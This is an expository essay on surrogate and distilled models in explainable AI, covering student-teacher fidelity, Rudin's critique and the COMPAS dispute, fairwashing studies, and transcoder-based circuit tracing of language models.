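These sample counts ignore computing time, which can be the larger obstacle. Suppose the outcome depends on only 5 of 100 yes-or-no features. Researchers believe that finding them from noisy data takes on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, steps. An analyst with a network that has already learned the rule can search quickly, by finding two inputs for which the network gives different answers, then changing half of the differing features at a time to see which half matters. About seven steps isolate one relevant feature.

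Decision trees are harder, because finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, even if the analyst can query a network but not look inside it. Boix-Adserà therefore uses the network's internal activations, the numbers its units compute on the way to an output. The method assumes a form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every path from the top of the hidden tree, such as "feature 3 is yes and feature 8 is no", some weighted sum of the activations, with weights that are not too large, must equal 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

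The algorithm has two phases:

1. It starts with single conditions and tests whether a weighted sum of activations can reproduce each one. It discards those that fail, extends the rest by one more condition, and tests again.
2. It uses dynamic programming to assemble the surviving paths into the tree that agrees best with the network.

Boix-Adserà proves that the limit on the weights bounds the number of combinations that can pass the test, which keeps the first phase manageable. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if all inputs are equally common, but otherwise it can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

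In experiments, Boix-Adserà generated random trees on 100 features, trained a neural network on examples from each one, and tried to recover the tree from the network. For all five trees of depth four, the most thorough search recovered a tree that was correct on essentially all inputs. It did the same for four of the five trees of depth five. For the fifth, it tested about 539,000 of about 2.5 billion possible combinations and recovered a tree that was correct on 97% of inputs. When the search kept only ten combinations at each step, the trees it recovered at depth five were correct on 69% to 81% of inputs.

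These networks learned from data that a small tree had generated. A network trained on loan records may not compute anything close to a small tree, and Boix-Adserà notes that distilling it into one may then be impossible. Still, the result suggests that even when an accurate simple model exists, training a large network and extracting the simple model from it may be easier than searching for the simple model directly in the data. People arguing about simplicity tend to overlook this use for complicated models.

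### Students that do not match their teachers

A student can have the same form as its teacher and still fail to copy it. Stanton and colleagues first distilled a small digit-reading network into another of the same form. With enough training images, the two agreed on over 99% of test cases. They then tried a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100. As they added artificial images to the student's training data, its agreement with the teacher rose but stayed below 80%. Its test accuracy, which had been higher than the teacher's with few artificial images, fell.

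Higher fidelity does not always reduce accuracy. When the teacher was an average of three networks, which made it considerably more accurate than the student, the student's accuracy rose slightly along with its fidelity. Copying the teacher more closely is more likely to help when the teacher is much more accurate than the student.

Stanton and colleagues tested three explanations for the poor match:

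**Capacity.** A student with the same architecture as its teacher can represent the teacher exactly, so lack of capacity cannot explain the failure. When the teacher was an average of several networks, making the student larger also had very little effect on fidelity.

**Data.** Stanton and colleagues tested whether more varied training images would show students more of the teacher's behaviour and so help them match it. With a teacher that averaged five networks, the best of many ways of altering and mixing images raised agreement only to 86%, compared with 84.5% for simple flips and crops. They also trained teachers on half of the data, then trained some students on the same half and others on the other half. The students trained on images the teacher hadn't seen matched it better but were less accurate.

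**Optimisation.** The student often failed to match the teacher even on its own training images. When those images were heavily altered, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only 60% of them. In a simpler test with a 20-layer network, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement only from 79% to 83%.

The 20-layer student then started training from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, the student ended up matching the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A perfect solution therefore existed, but the training method could not find it from a random start. Starting from the teacher's own initial weights made no difference.

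For this reason, low fidelity is weak evidence that a neural student is too simple, as it is for a greedy tree. Stanton and colleagues also found a benefit of fidelity that accuracy does not measure. When the teacher was an average of several networks, the most faithful student was always the best calibrated, meaning its probabilities best matched how often it was right.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar separation in language models. They compared training students with a teacher to ordinary fine-tuning of the same students on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. With a teacher, a student with half a billion parameters improved by 10.4% on mathematics and 7.8% on common-sense questions. A student with seven billion parameters improved by only 0.2% and 1.9%, perhaps because it could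 already do most of what its teacher could.

Student models that agreed more often with their teachers did not do better. On two of six sets of mathematics problems, the correlation between agreement and performance was clearly negative (−0.63 and −0.37), and on the other four it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ramesh and colleagues also found that similarity in wording between the students' and teachers' written reasoning did not predict performance.

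The students still depended on their teachers. When Ramesh and colleagues added a lot of random noise to a teacher's logits, one student's mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. The correlations pool students of different sizes, which benefit from distillation to different degrees, so they do not show that a particular student would perform worse if it were more faithful. Even the smallest student is far too large for a person to read, so the study provides evidence about fidelity and accuracy but not about interpretable models.

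### Teachers that sample their answers

Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a teacher answers "yes" with probability 0.7, a single sampled answer has a variance of 0.21, the same as a single record of re-arrest with that probability. The advantage of a soft label disappears unless the analyst can see the probability or ask the question repeatedly. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that in linear regression, averaging k answers to each question reduces the noise in the training data, and the resulting variation between students, in proportion to 1/k. Analysts cannot average real outcomes this way, because each defendant has only one record for the two years after release.

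Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, measured how much this randomness limits agreement. Their teacher was a language model playing 200 traders in a simulated stock market. One run of 102 trading days took 203,100 calls to the model. They trained a much smaller network, the student, on the record of that run to decide whether each trader buys or sells. The student always gives the same answer to the same inputs.

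The researchers tested the teacher's consistency by repeating 1,998 of its test decisions 20 times each. In one version, the teacher kept its original written analysis of the market; in the other, it wrote a new one each time. They measured agreement by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on recorded purchases and recorded sales, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

| | Fresh answer from the teacher | Student | Ratio |
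|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis kept | 93.7% | 91.0% | 97.1% |
| New analysis written | 78.6% | 72.5% | 92.3% |

With a new analysis, the teacher's decision differed from its recorded one more than a fifth of the time. The student matched the recorded decisions only 72.5% of the time, but much of that shortfall comes from the teacher's randomness.

A student can, however, agree with the teacher more often than the teacher agrees with itself. If a teacher buys with probability 0.7, two of its answers agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), but a student that always buys agrees with the teacher 70% of the time. Niu and colleagues therefore warn that the ratio can exceed 100%. The ratio also makes weak students look better than they are, since a constant guess scores 53% in the first version and 64% in the second.

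Comparing the student's preferred answer with the teacher's most frequent answer avoids this problem. They matched in 93% of cases when the original analysis was available, but in only 77% when the student had to produce its own. Some mismatches may be near ties, where 20 repetitions are too few to establish which answer the teacher gives most often. The rest are failures to match the teacher that its randomness does not explain.

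## Whether an imperfect explanation is good enough

A distilled student model replaces its teacher, so differences between their predictions do harm only if they make the student's predictions worse. When a surrogate model is used to explain a black box, the black box still makes the decisions, so the explanation is wrong wherever the two models' predictions differ. Rudin concludes that people should not rely on such explanations for high-stakes decisions such as parole or medical treatment. Others reply that an explanation can be wrong in places and still be useful.

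### Rudin's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a simple explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. An explanation that people keep beside a black box must therefore be wrong about some cases.
3. The people who rely on it cannot tell which cases those are.
4. In high-stakes decisions, people should therefore use an interpretable model instead of an explained black box whenever one that performs equally well is available.

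Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. Rudin argues that since a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust them, and so nobody can trust the black box.

The first premise is true of predictions, but a surrogate can match a black box's predictions while using different inputs. A surrogate with perfect fidelity can therefore replace the black box, but may not explain how the black box works. For example, the surrogate might use race where the black box uses age and criminal history. A defendant would then be misinformed if they concluded from the surrogate that the black box had rated them high-risk because they were black.

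Rao (2025) proved that any function simpler than the model f differs from it on some input, so a simpler surrogate meant to cover every case must be wrong somewhere. But some explanations answer a much narrower question, and these can be exactly right.

The third premise is only partly true. A bank that has both the black box's and the surrogate's answers about an applicant can see whether they differ, but not whether matching answers have the same reasons behind them. Distrusting the explanation also does not justify distrusting the black box, because test data can show how often the black box predicts correctly even if nobody can explain it.

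Rudin's conclusion is easiest to accept when an interpretable model performs as well as the black box. The interpretable model is then preferable even if good explanations of the black box exist, because nobody has to build and check a second model. If the black box is more accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a faithful explanation, and the premises don't help with that decision. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but the recent lead of foundation models on tabular data makes such cases more likely. For these, a weaker rule that Rudin also proposes seems more suitable. It would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

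Some of Rudin's reasons do not depend on fidelity at all. COMPAS asks for more than 130 answers, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. Even a perfect explanation of COMPAS would not correct those errors. (The share with an error that matters would be much lower if, as equivant says, only a few of the answers affect the risk score.)

### The dispute over ProPublica's model of COMPAS

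ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes two kinds of test for racial bias. One used a surrogate, a logistic regression that predicted whether a defendant would get a medium or high score rather than a low one. The regression was fitted to 6,172 defendants, using their race, age, sex, prior offences and current charge, and whether they reoffended in the next two years. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. The regression's coefficients imply that a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors and a felony charge, who did not reoffend, had an 18% chance of a higher score, compared with 26% for a black man with the same characteristics.

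The other test compared the scores with who went on to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias and said that ProPublica had misspecified its regression models. Rudin, Wang and Coker made a more detailed objection by partly reconstructing COMPAS. According to its documentation, only a person's age and age at first arrest can lower the score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to people with no criminal history and no other risk factors. These lowest scores lie on a curve, not on the straight line they would form if COMPAS depended on age linearly, as documented. The raw general score falls by 0.056 points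 a year until about age 33, by 0.032 until 50, and by 0.021 after that.

The three researchers then subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Including race improved the predictions very little. For boosted trees, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS probably depends on race weakly, if at all.

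Their main criticism of ProPublica, that it used a linear term for age, is inaccurate as stated, because ProPublica's regression put people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A related objection still holds, because these groups are wide. The regression treats people aged 26 and 44 alike, although their scores differ by about 0.75 points on the reconstructed curve. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so black defendants in the middle group were probably younger on average than white defendants in it, and the regression may have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

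The evidence on the other side is also weaker than it looks. In the linear version of the reconstruction, adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.572 to 0.562, but between two equally large groups, even that reduction requires an average difference of at least 0.21 points, about as much as four years of age make to the score of someone under 33. This doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, because the researchers had none of the 22 answers about education, work and substance abuse that go into the general score. If those answers are correlated with race, they could account for the difference.

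Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify the reconstruction. Two teams fitted models to much the same scores and reached opposite conclusions about race, which supports the premise that users cannot tell where an explanation is wrong. One remedy is to examine many surrogates instead of one. Rudin and colleagues cite Fisher and co-authors, who searched all the models that approximate COMPAS well for the ones that depend on race the most and the least.

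ProPublica's error rates do not depend on any surrogate, so this dispute does not affect them, but Rudin and colleagues question what the rates mean. A rule that predicts re-arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger also has a false positive rate about 10 points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, so age alone could produce roughly half of COMPAS's 21-point gap.

### Explanations that hide the use of race or gender

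COMPAS's critics and defenders were trying to describe it correctly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, instead tested whether a misleading surrogate could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most favored past jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

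Lakkaraju and Bastani then used the records of about 32,000 defendants to build a set of rules that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. The rules classified 83.3% of test cases correctly. The researchers treated these rules as the black box and fitted three surrogates to them. Each of 41 students saw either the real model or one surrogate, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

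| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The real model | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 9% and 70%. The students trusted the model if they saw no mention of race or gender, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

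The surrogates could leave out race and gender because other features were correlated with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can hide the black box's use of a prohibited feature. In their proof, two features are equal for every person, and the black box uses the prohibited one while the surrogate uses the permitted one. No test on real people could tell the two models apart, but someone who could run the black box on invented people could easily do so by changing one feature and leaving the other alone.

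The surrogate that 88% of students trusted was a misleading explanation of the black box, but it would accurately show how decisions were made if it replaced the black box. It disagreed with the black box on 1.8% of cases, so its accuracy must be between 81.5% and 85.1%. A court that switched to the surrogate would stop using race as an input. But the court would make almost the same decisions, so most of the differences between groups would remain.

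Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated this kind of deception. They define fairwashing as promoting a false perception that a model respects ethical values. Their program adapts CORELS to search for rule lists that minimise:

(1 − β) × (disagreement with the black box) + β × (unfairness) + λ × (number of rules)

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and a higher β makes the program give more weight to how fair a list looks. The program produces many lists, and a dishonest company can pick the most convenient one.

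The black boxes were random forests. On census data, the forest's rates of predicting a high income differed by 13 points between men and women. The best rule list showed a difference of 5.8 points and agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people. On ProPublica's data, the difference by race was 17 points for the forest and 8 for the rule list, and the two agreed on only 74.8% of people, which should not satisfy a careful auditor.

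Single decisions were easier to disguise. The test covered 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose nearest neighbours in the data showed a clear gender gap. For each woman, the program found a rule list that gave the same answer as the forest and showed no gender gap among those neighbours.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such surrogates also work for people other than those they were built to convince, and even for other black boxes, which makes them hard to detect. The paper proposes measuring the risk by how much unfairness varies among all the high-fidelity surrogates. If it varies widely, a company can choose a surrogate that gives the answer it wants. An auditor who has the black box's decisions and knows each person's group can avoid the problem by comparing the groups' decision rates directly. Fairwashing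 is mainly a danger to people who see only the explanation, such as rejected applicants.

### Unequal fidelity between groups

A surrogate built in good faith can also describe a model more accurately for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, using neural networks and logistic regressions as black boxes on four datasets. The table shows how many percentage points the lowest group's fidelity fell below the average when the black box was a neural network.

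| Prediction (groups compared) | LIME | Additive model | Sparse tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam (five racial groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending (two racial groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large for the bar exam and small almost everywhere else, including for reoffending. When the black box was a logistic regression, no gap exceeded 3.7 points. The worst-served group was not always the minority.

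SHAP divides each prediction into feature contributions that add up exactly to the prediction. It had no gaps when it used every feature, but gaps appeared when it was restricted to a few. LIME's gaps were also larger when it used fewer features. Retraining LIME to give more weight to cases it had matched badly reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets. Giving the groups equal weight when fitting trees mostly did not help.

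Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the harm by simulating a law-school admissions officer who relies on explanations. They calculated that unequal fidelity could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants a year. But they took the officer's chances of deciding correctly from studies of a different task, and they say that only studies of real users could confirm the result.

They also prove a theorem that helps explain why fairwashing is possible. If a surrogate's error counts as +1 when it wrongly predicts "yes" and −1 when it wrongly predicts "no", the surrogate misstates the gap between two groups' rates of "yes" by exactly the difference between their average errors. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants, who make up a tenth of all applicants. If a surrogate wrongly predicts approval for another 10% of minority applicants,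 the gap disappears, yet the surrogate disagrees with the model on only 1% of all applicants, so its fidelity is 99%.

Equal fidelity for both groups doesn't prevent this. If the surrogate wrongly approves 5% of the minority and wrongly rejects 5% of the majority, its fidelity is 95% for each group, and the gap disappears again. Anyone who uses a surrogate to look for discrimination should check its approval rate for each group against the black box's.

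### Explanations as idealisations

The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas behaves this way, but the law still helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that surrogates such as LIME's work in much the same way. The paper responds to the "rationalization objection" that surrogates merely rationalise decisions, because they compute something different from the black box and sometimes make different predictions. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that understanding requires perfect fidelity or a similar algorithm. On this view, an explanation can be wrong about some cases and still deserve some trust.

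The 2020 paper *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* takes the stricter view that scientific explanations must be true, and that what AI researchers call explanations are something different. Fleisher could drop the word "explanation" and still maintain that a false model helps people understand a true one.

Telling good idealisations from bad ones is harder. *SIDEs* (2024) contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. Both the gas law and the pollution model contain false assumptions, but the five-kilometre limit changed the answer to the question people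 cared about, which was who caused the pollution. By the same test, a surrogate that omits race may be good enough for guessing most defendants' scores, but not for finding out whether the model discriminates.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter also compare surrogates to scientific models in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), but they do so to warn that a local approximation may be inaccurate outside its domain. They add that calling it an explanation suggests reliable knowledge of how the whole model works. Engineers know roughly when the gas law fails, but a loan applicant who receives a LIME explanation is unlikely to know how wide a neighbourhood it covers, although the bank could measure this and tell them.

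The defence therefore succeeds when users know what a surrogate is good for, and it shows that an explanation can contain errors and still be useful. But it doesn't answer Rudin's recommendation, because a bank can replace its black box with a simpler model, whereas the ideal gas law can only describe a gas.

### Exact answers to partial questions

A bank can tell an applicant something true about its model without describing the whole model. For example, it might tell her that the model would have approved her loan if she had owed $1,000 less. The bank can check this statement, called a counterfactual explanation, by running the model once on the altered application. Such an explanation can be exactly right, which contradicts the premise that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere.

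Rudin gives another example, a model that denies a loan if any condition on a list holds, such as "at least 4 bad past trades". Even if the list had hundreds of conditions, the bank could fully justify a denial by showing the applicant just one that applied to her. That explanation would be short and exact, even though nobody could take in the whole model.

A partial explanation can also be what people need most. A parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez after a mistake in the data used for his COMPAS score. He found the mistake but could not show that it had affected the score. Rudin and colleagues use the case to argue for publishing the formula, but running COMPAS again with the corrected data would also have shown whether the mistake changed his score.

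Rudin objects that a counterfactual should describe the easiest change for the applicant, but the bank doesn't know whether she would find it easier to save money or get a better-paid job. A counterfactual that describes the harder change is less useful to her but can still be true.

Selective explanation is a more serious problem. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, without telling her that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. Letting applicants or regulators choose the questions would help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more law students an interactive tool that could show how the bail model treated people of different races and genders, and only one trusted the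 model.

### Auditing a model one cannot replace

Rudin's recommendation is for people who can choose which model to use. ProPublica could not choose Broward County's risk score, COMPAS, and a regulator investigating a lender usually cannot choose the lender's model. They need to study the fixed model itself. An accurate list of three rules for predicting re-arrest would not tell ProPublica how COMPAS treats anyone. This reply is compatible with all three premises, since its only claim is that the recommendation does not apply to auditors. It succeeds, and Rudin's own work supports it, because the partial reconstruction of COMPAS was an audit of this kind.

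Auditors still have to decide how much to infer from a surrogate. Rudin and colleagues criticise several surrogate audits of COMPAS, including ProPublica's and the additive models of Tan and colleagues, because the public data lack many of the score's inputs. If age is correlated with the missing inputs, a surrogate will attribute some of their effect to age, and more data without those inputs would not solve this.

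An auditor who can run the model on invented cases can vary a defendant's age, hold everything else fixed, and see how the score changes. An auditor who has data on outcomes can compare error rates between groups, as ProPublica did, without fitting a surrogate model. With either kind of access, a surrogate is most useful for suggesting what to test.

The law may not provide that access. Rudin notes that it is unclear whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires explanations of automated decisions to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Aïvodji and colleagues think dishonest companies could exploit the lack of a definition of a valid explanation. A right to have the model run on cases the auditor chooses would be harder to evade than a right to an explanation, because the company would no longer decide what the auditor sees.

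## Neural networks and language models

Most people who study a large neural network must, like an auditor, treat the model as fixed, because they have no simple model that could replace it. They have little reason to expect that noise in the data will let a simple model match the network, because the labels of photographs contain little noise, and very large networks far outperform simple models on text even though the next word is uncertain. Some researchers therefore build a readable approximation of a finished network and accept some loss of fidelity. Others train a network to be readable from the start, which can reduce accuracy or require much more computing power.

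### Substituting readable parts

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position, using units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one explains little about the model.

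Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, fitted a more readable substitute for the MLPs in two of Anthropic's models, a research model with 18 layers and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, consists of millions of replacement neurons called features. Each feature reads information at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises:

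(sum over layers of the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's) + λ × (penalty for active features)

This objective, like a surrogate's usual one, combines disagreement with a penalty for complexity, but it measures disagreement with the output of each MLP instead of the model's final answer. The penalty leaves on the order of a hundred features active at each token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which might all mention Texas.

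The resulting replacement model runs the original's attention layers unchanged and uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, Ameisen and colleagues had kept only prompts on which the original was right but gave the right token less than 80% probability, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The sample also left out every prompt that the original gets wrong, where a disagreement cannot lower accuracy, so the 50% figure does not mean a 50-point loss of accuracy on ordinary text.

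To explain the output for one prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's remaining errors. For each MLP, they add a constant, called an error node, equal to the MLP's output minus the transcoder's. If an MLP outputs 5 and the features add up to 4.2, the error node supplies 0.8. They also freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version reproduces the original exactly on that prompt, but it would do so even if the transcoder were bad. Ameisen and colleagues compare this local surrogate to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

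A more informative measure is how much of the computation runs through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace through features all the way back to the prompt. In a representative example it was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a simpler design that fits a separate transcoder to each layer. The completeness score, which gives partial credit for tracing only some of the steps, was 0.80 for the first design and 0.78 for the simpler one. A later change to the cross-layer design improved the replacement score only slightly. On a different set of 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a score of 0.617 when the layers share one budget of active features and 0.577 when each layer has its own. The error nodes can matter a great deal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier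 kind of feature circuit in which removing them severely disrupted the model.

Even the traceable part is too large to read, because a short prompt can produce millions of connections between features. Researchers therefore prune the graph of connections and count whatever they remove as error. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
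|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

As with the decision trees fitted to a diagonal boundary, a smaller explanation of a fixed model captures less of it.

### Does the replacement work the same way?

A replacement model can match the original's output through different internal steps, so researchers test its explanations by intervening on the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model, like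 the replacement, uses an intermediate step involving the state.

The researchers obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Some failures occur because the graphs don't explain attention. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. But the graph showed only that the model copied the letter from the correct option, not how it had identified that option. Another prompt was a request for malware in deliberately garbled spelling. Almost all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Someone checking a model for safety would especially want explanations of its responses to unusual prompts like this one.

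Ameisen and colleagues also made small changes inside both the corrected replacement and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. Larger transcoders matched the original's outputs more often but did slightly worse on this test, so a replacement can become more faithful to the original's outputs while becoming less faithful to its mechanism.

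Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar conflict. They kept only the most active of the model's own neurons at each token, instead of learning new features, and corrected the result with one trained linear map. In earlier comparisons without the correction, neurons had done worse than transcoders on every measure. With the correction, neurons preserved the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, but transcoders still reproduced the MLPs' outputs better. So some of what a transcoder learns seems to have little effect on what the model does.

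Many transcoder features also varied between training runs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders of the same size on one layer, about 9,800 of the 32,000 features in one had a close match in the other. With a million features in each, only about 22,000 did. At the smaller size, most of the matching features were near-copies of single neurons. But transcoders were much better than single neurons at picking out specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. The features that are easiest to name may not be the most informative about the original network.

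The method also works on image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, without error correction. The new images kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. How closely they match depends on whether the user cares about the general scene or the fine detail.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

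Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement could match a network perfectly on its training text and still compute a different function. Its errors might appear only on unfamiliar text. The researchers try to reduce this risk by training the replacement on varied text and by matching every layer rather than only the output.

Simplified networks are generally less faithful to the original on new kinds of input than on familiar ones. Researchers have found this when simplifying networks with tools such as singular value decomposition, which keeps the main directions of variation in a network's internal activity and discards the rest. The gap appeared consistently on tests of systematic generalisation, the ability to apply a learned pattern to new combinations. In some cases the original handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version failed, while in others the simplified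 version did better.

As with any surrogate, better performance on new inputs is an advantage only if the simplified version will replace the network. Otherwise, the simplified version hides mistakes that the network will make. The pruned tree that matches a forest on every recorded defendant has the same weakness, but its builder can list the regions that pruning removed, whereas nobody can list all the ways in which a new text might differ from the training text.

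### Explanations as answers to causal questions

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar false findings. In the paper's demonstration, a simple classifier could use the internal activity of an untrained network with random weights to partly predict whether a film review was positive.

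The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate that answers causal questions about a network, such as "What would the output be if this unit were off?" A researcher has to choose which questions matter, which forms of explanation to allow, and how to measure a wrong answer. The risk of an explanation e is then:

average over the chosen questions of (error of e's answer)

Suppose the only question is "What does the network predict for x?", with x drawn from the population, and each wrong answer counts as 1. The risk is then P(g(x) ≠ f(x)), the probability that the explanation g and the network f give different outputs, which an ordinary surrogate minimises. The lowest risk among the allowed explanations, which the paper calls residual risk, is one minus the fidelity ceiling. Adding questions about internal changes makes the test stricter, and a surrogate that matches the network's outputs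 perfectly may fail it.

The main concern in the paper is that several incompatible explanations may have equally low risk. Suppose that two units, A and B, are always on or off together, and that either is enough to make a network output "yes". A common way to test a proposed circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. A circuit containing only A passes, and so does one containing only B. A researcher who stops after finding one of them will report it as the whole mechanism, although it is only half.

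This reverses the role of the Rashomon effect. A large set of equally good models helps people who want to predict re-arrest, because they can use any of them and one may be simple. But a large set of equally good explanations is a problem when people explain a fixed network, because even a simple explanation that is easy to find can describe mechanisms the network doesn't use.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends asking more varied questions, reporting every explanation that fits, and running the same analysis on randomised networks. Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach the conventional 5% significance threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. This test can show that a method finds patterns even in randomised networks, but it gives no basis for choosing between circuits A and B.

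### Studying an open model to explain a closed one

Outsiders often cannot inspect a commercial language model, so they study one with public weights and hope that the findings also apply to the closed model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from four families. The paper calls the open model a surrogate, although it was not fitted to the closed one.

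One of their tests used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured each model's log-odds of answering "yes", then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed, which they call the sentence's attribution. The median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the attributions. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the figure for attributions fell to 0.17. Two models can therefore give similar answers while relying on different parts of the text.

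Much of the gap between 0.72 and 0.45, however, comes from the mix of questions. Two models that usually answer correctly will both give high log-odds when the right answer is "yes" and low log-odds when it is "no". That alone produces a strong correlation, even if their levels of confidence within each group are barely related. Among questions whose right answer was "yes", the medians were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. Among the "yes" questions that both models answered correctly, the median was lower for predictions (0.21) than for attributions (0.56). The study shows that models can agree on predictions without agreeing on reasons, but it does not show that they always agree more on predictions.

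An open model's usefulness also depends on the question. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the other cases, the guess was right 47% of the time. Because the strength of support is measured from Qwen's own results, an auditor could use it to decide when to trust the guess.

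The models distributed their attention over the text in very similar ways (a median squared correlation of 0.90), but one model's attention was almost no help in predicting which deletions would affect another's answer (0.002).

### Image models with a readable last step

A builder can restrict a network's form before training instead of explaining the finished network. For photographs, Rudin and colleagues accept networks that do this with prototypes. Such a network turns each patch of a photograph into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the stored lists for certain patches of training photographs. It then weights the similarity scores and adds them up for each possible answer. A reader can see, for instance, that the network labelled a bird a cardinal mainly because its crest resembled one in a training photograph.

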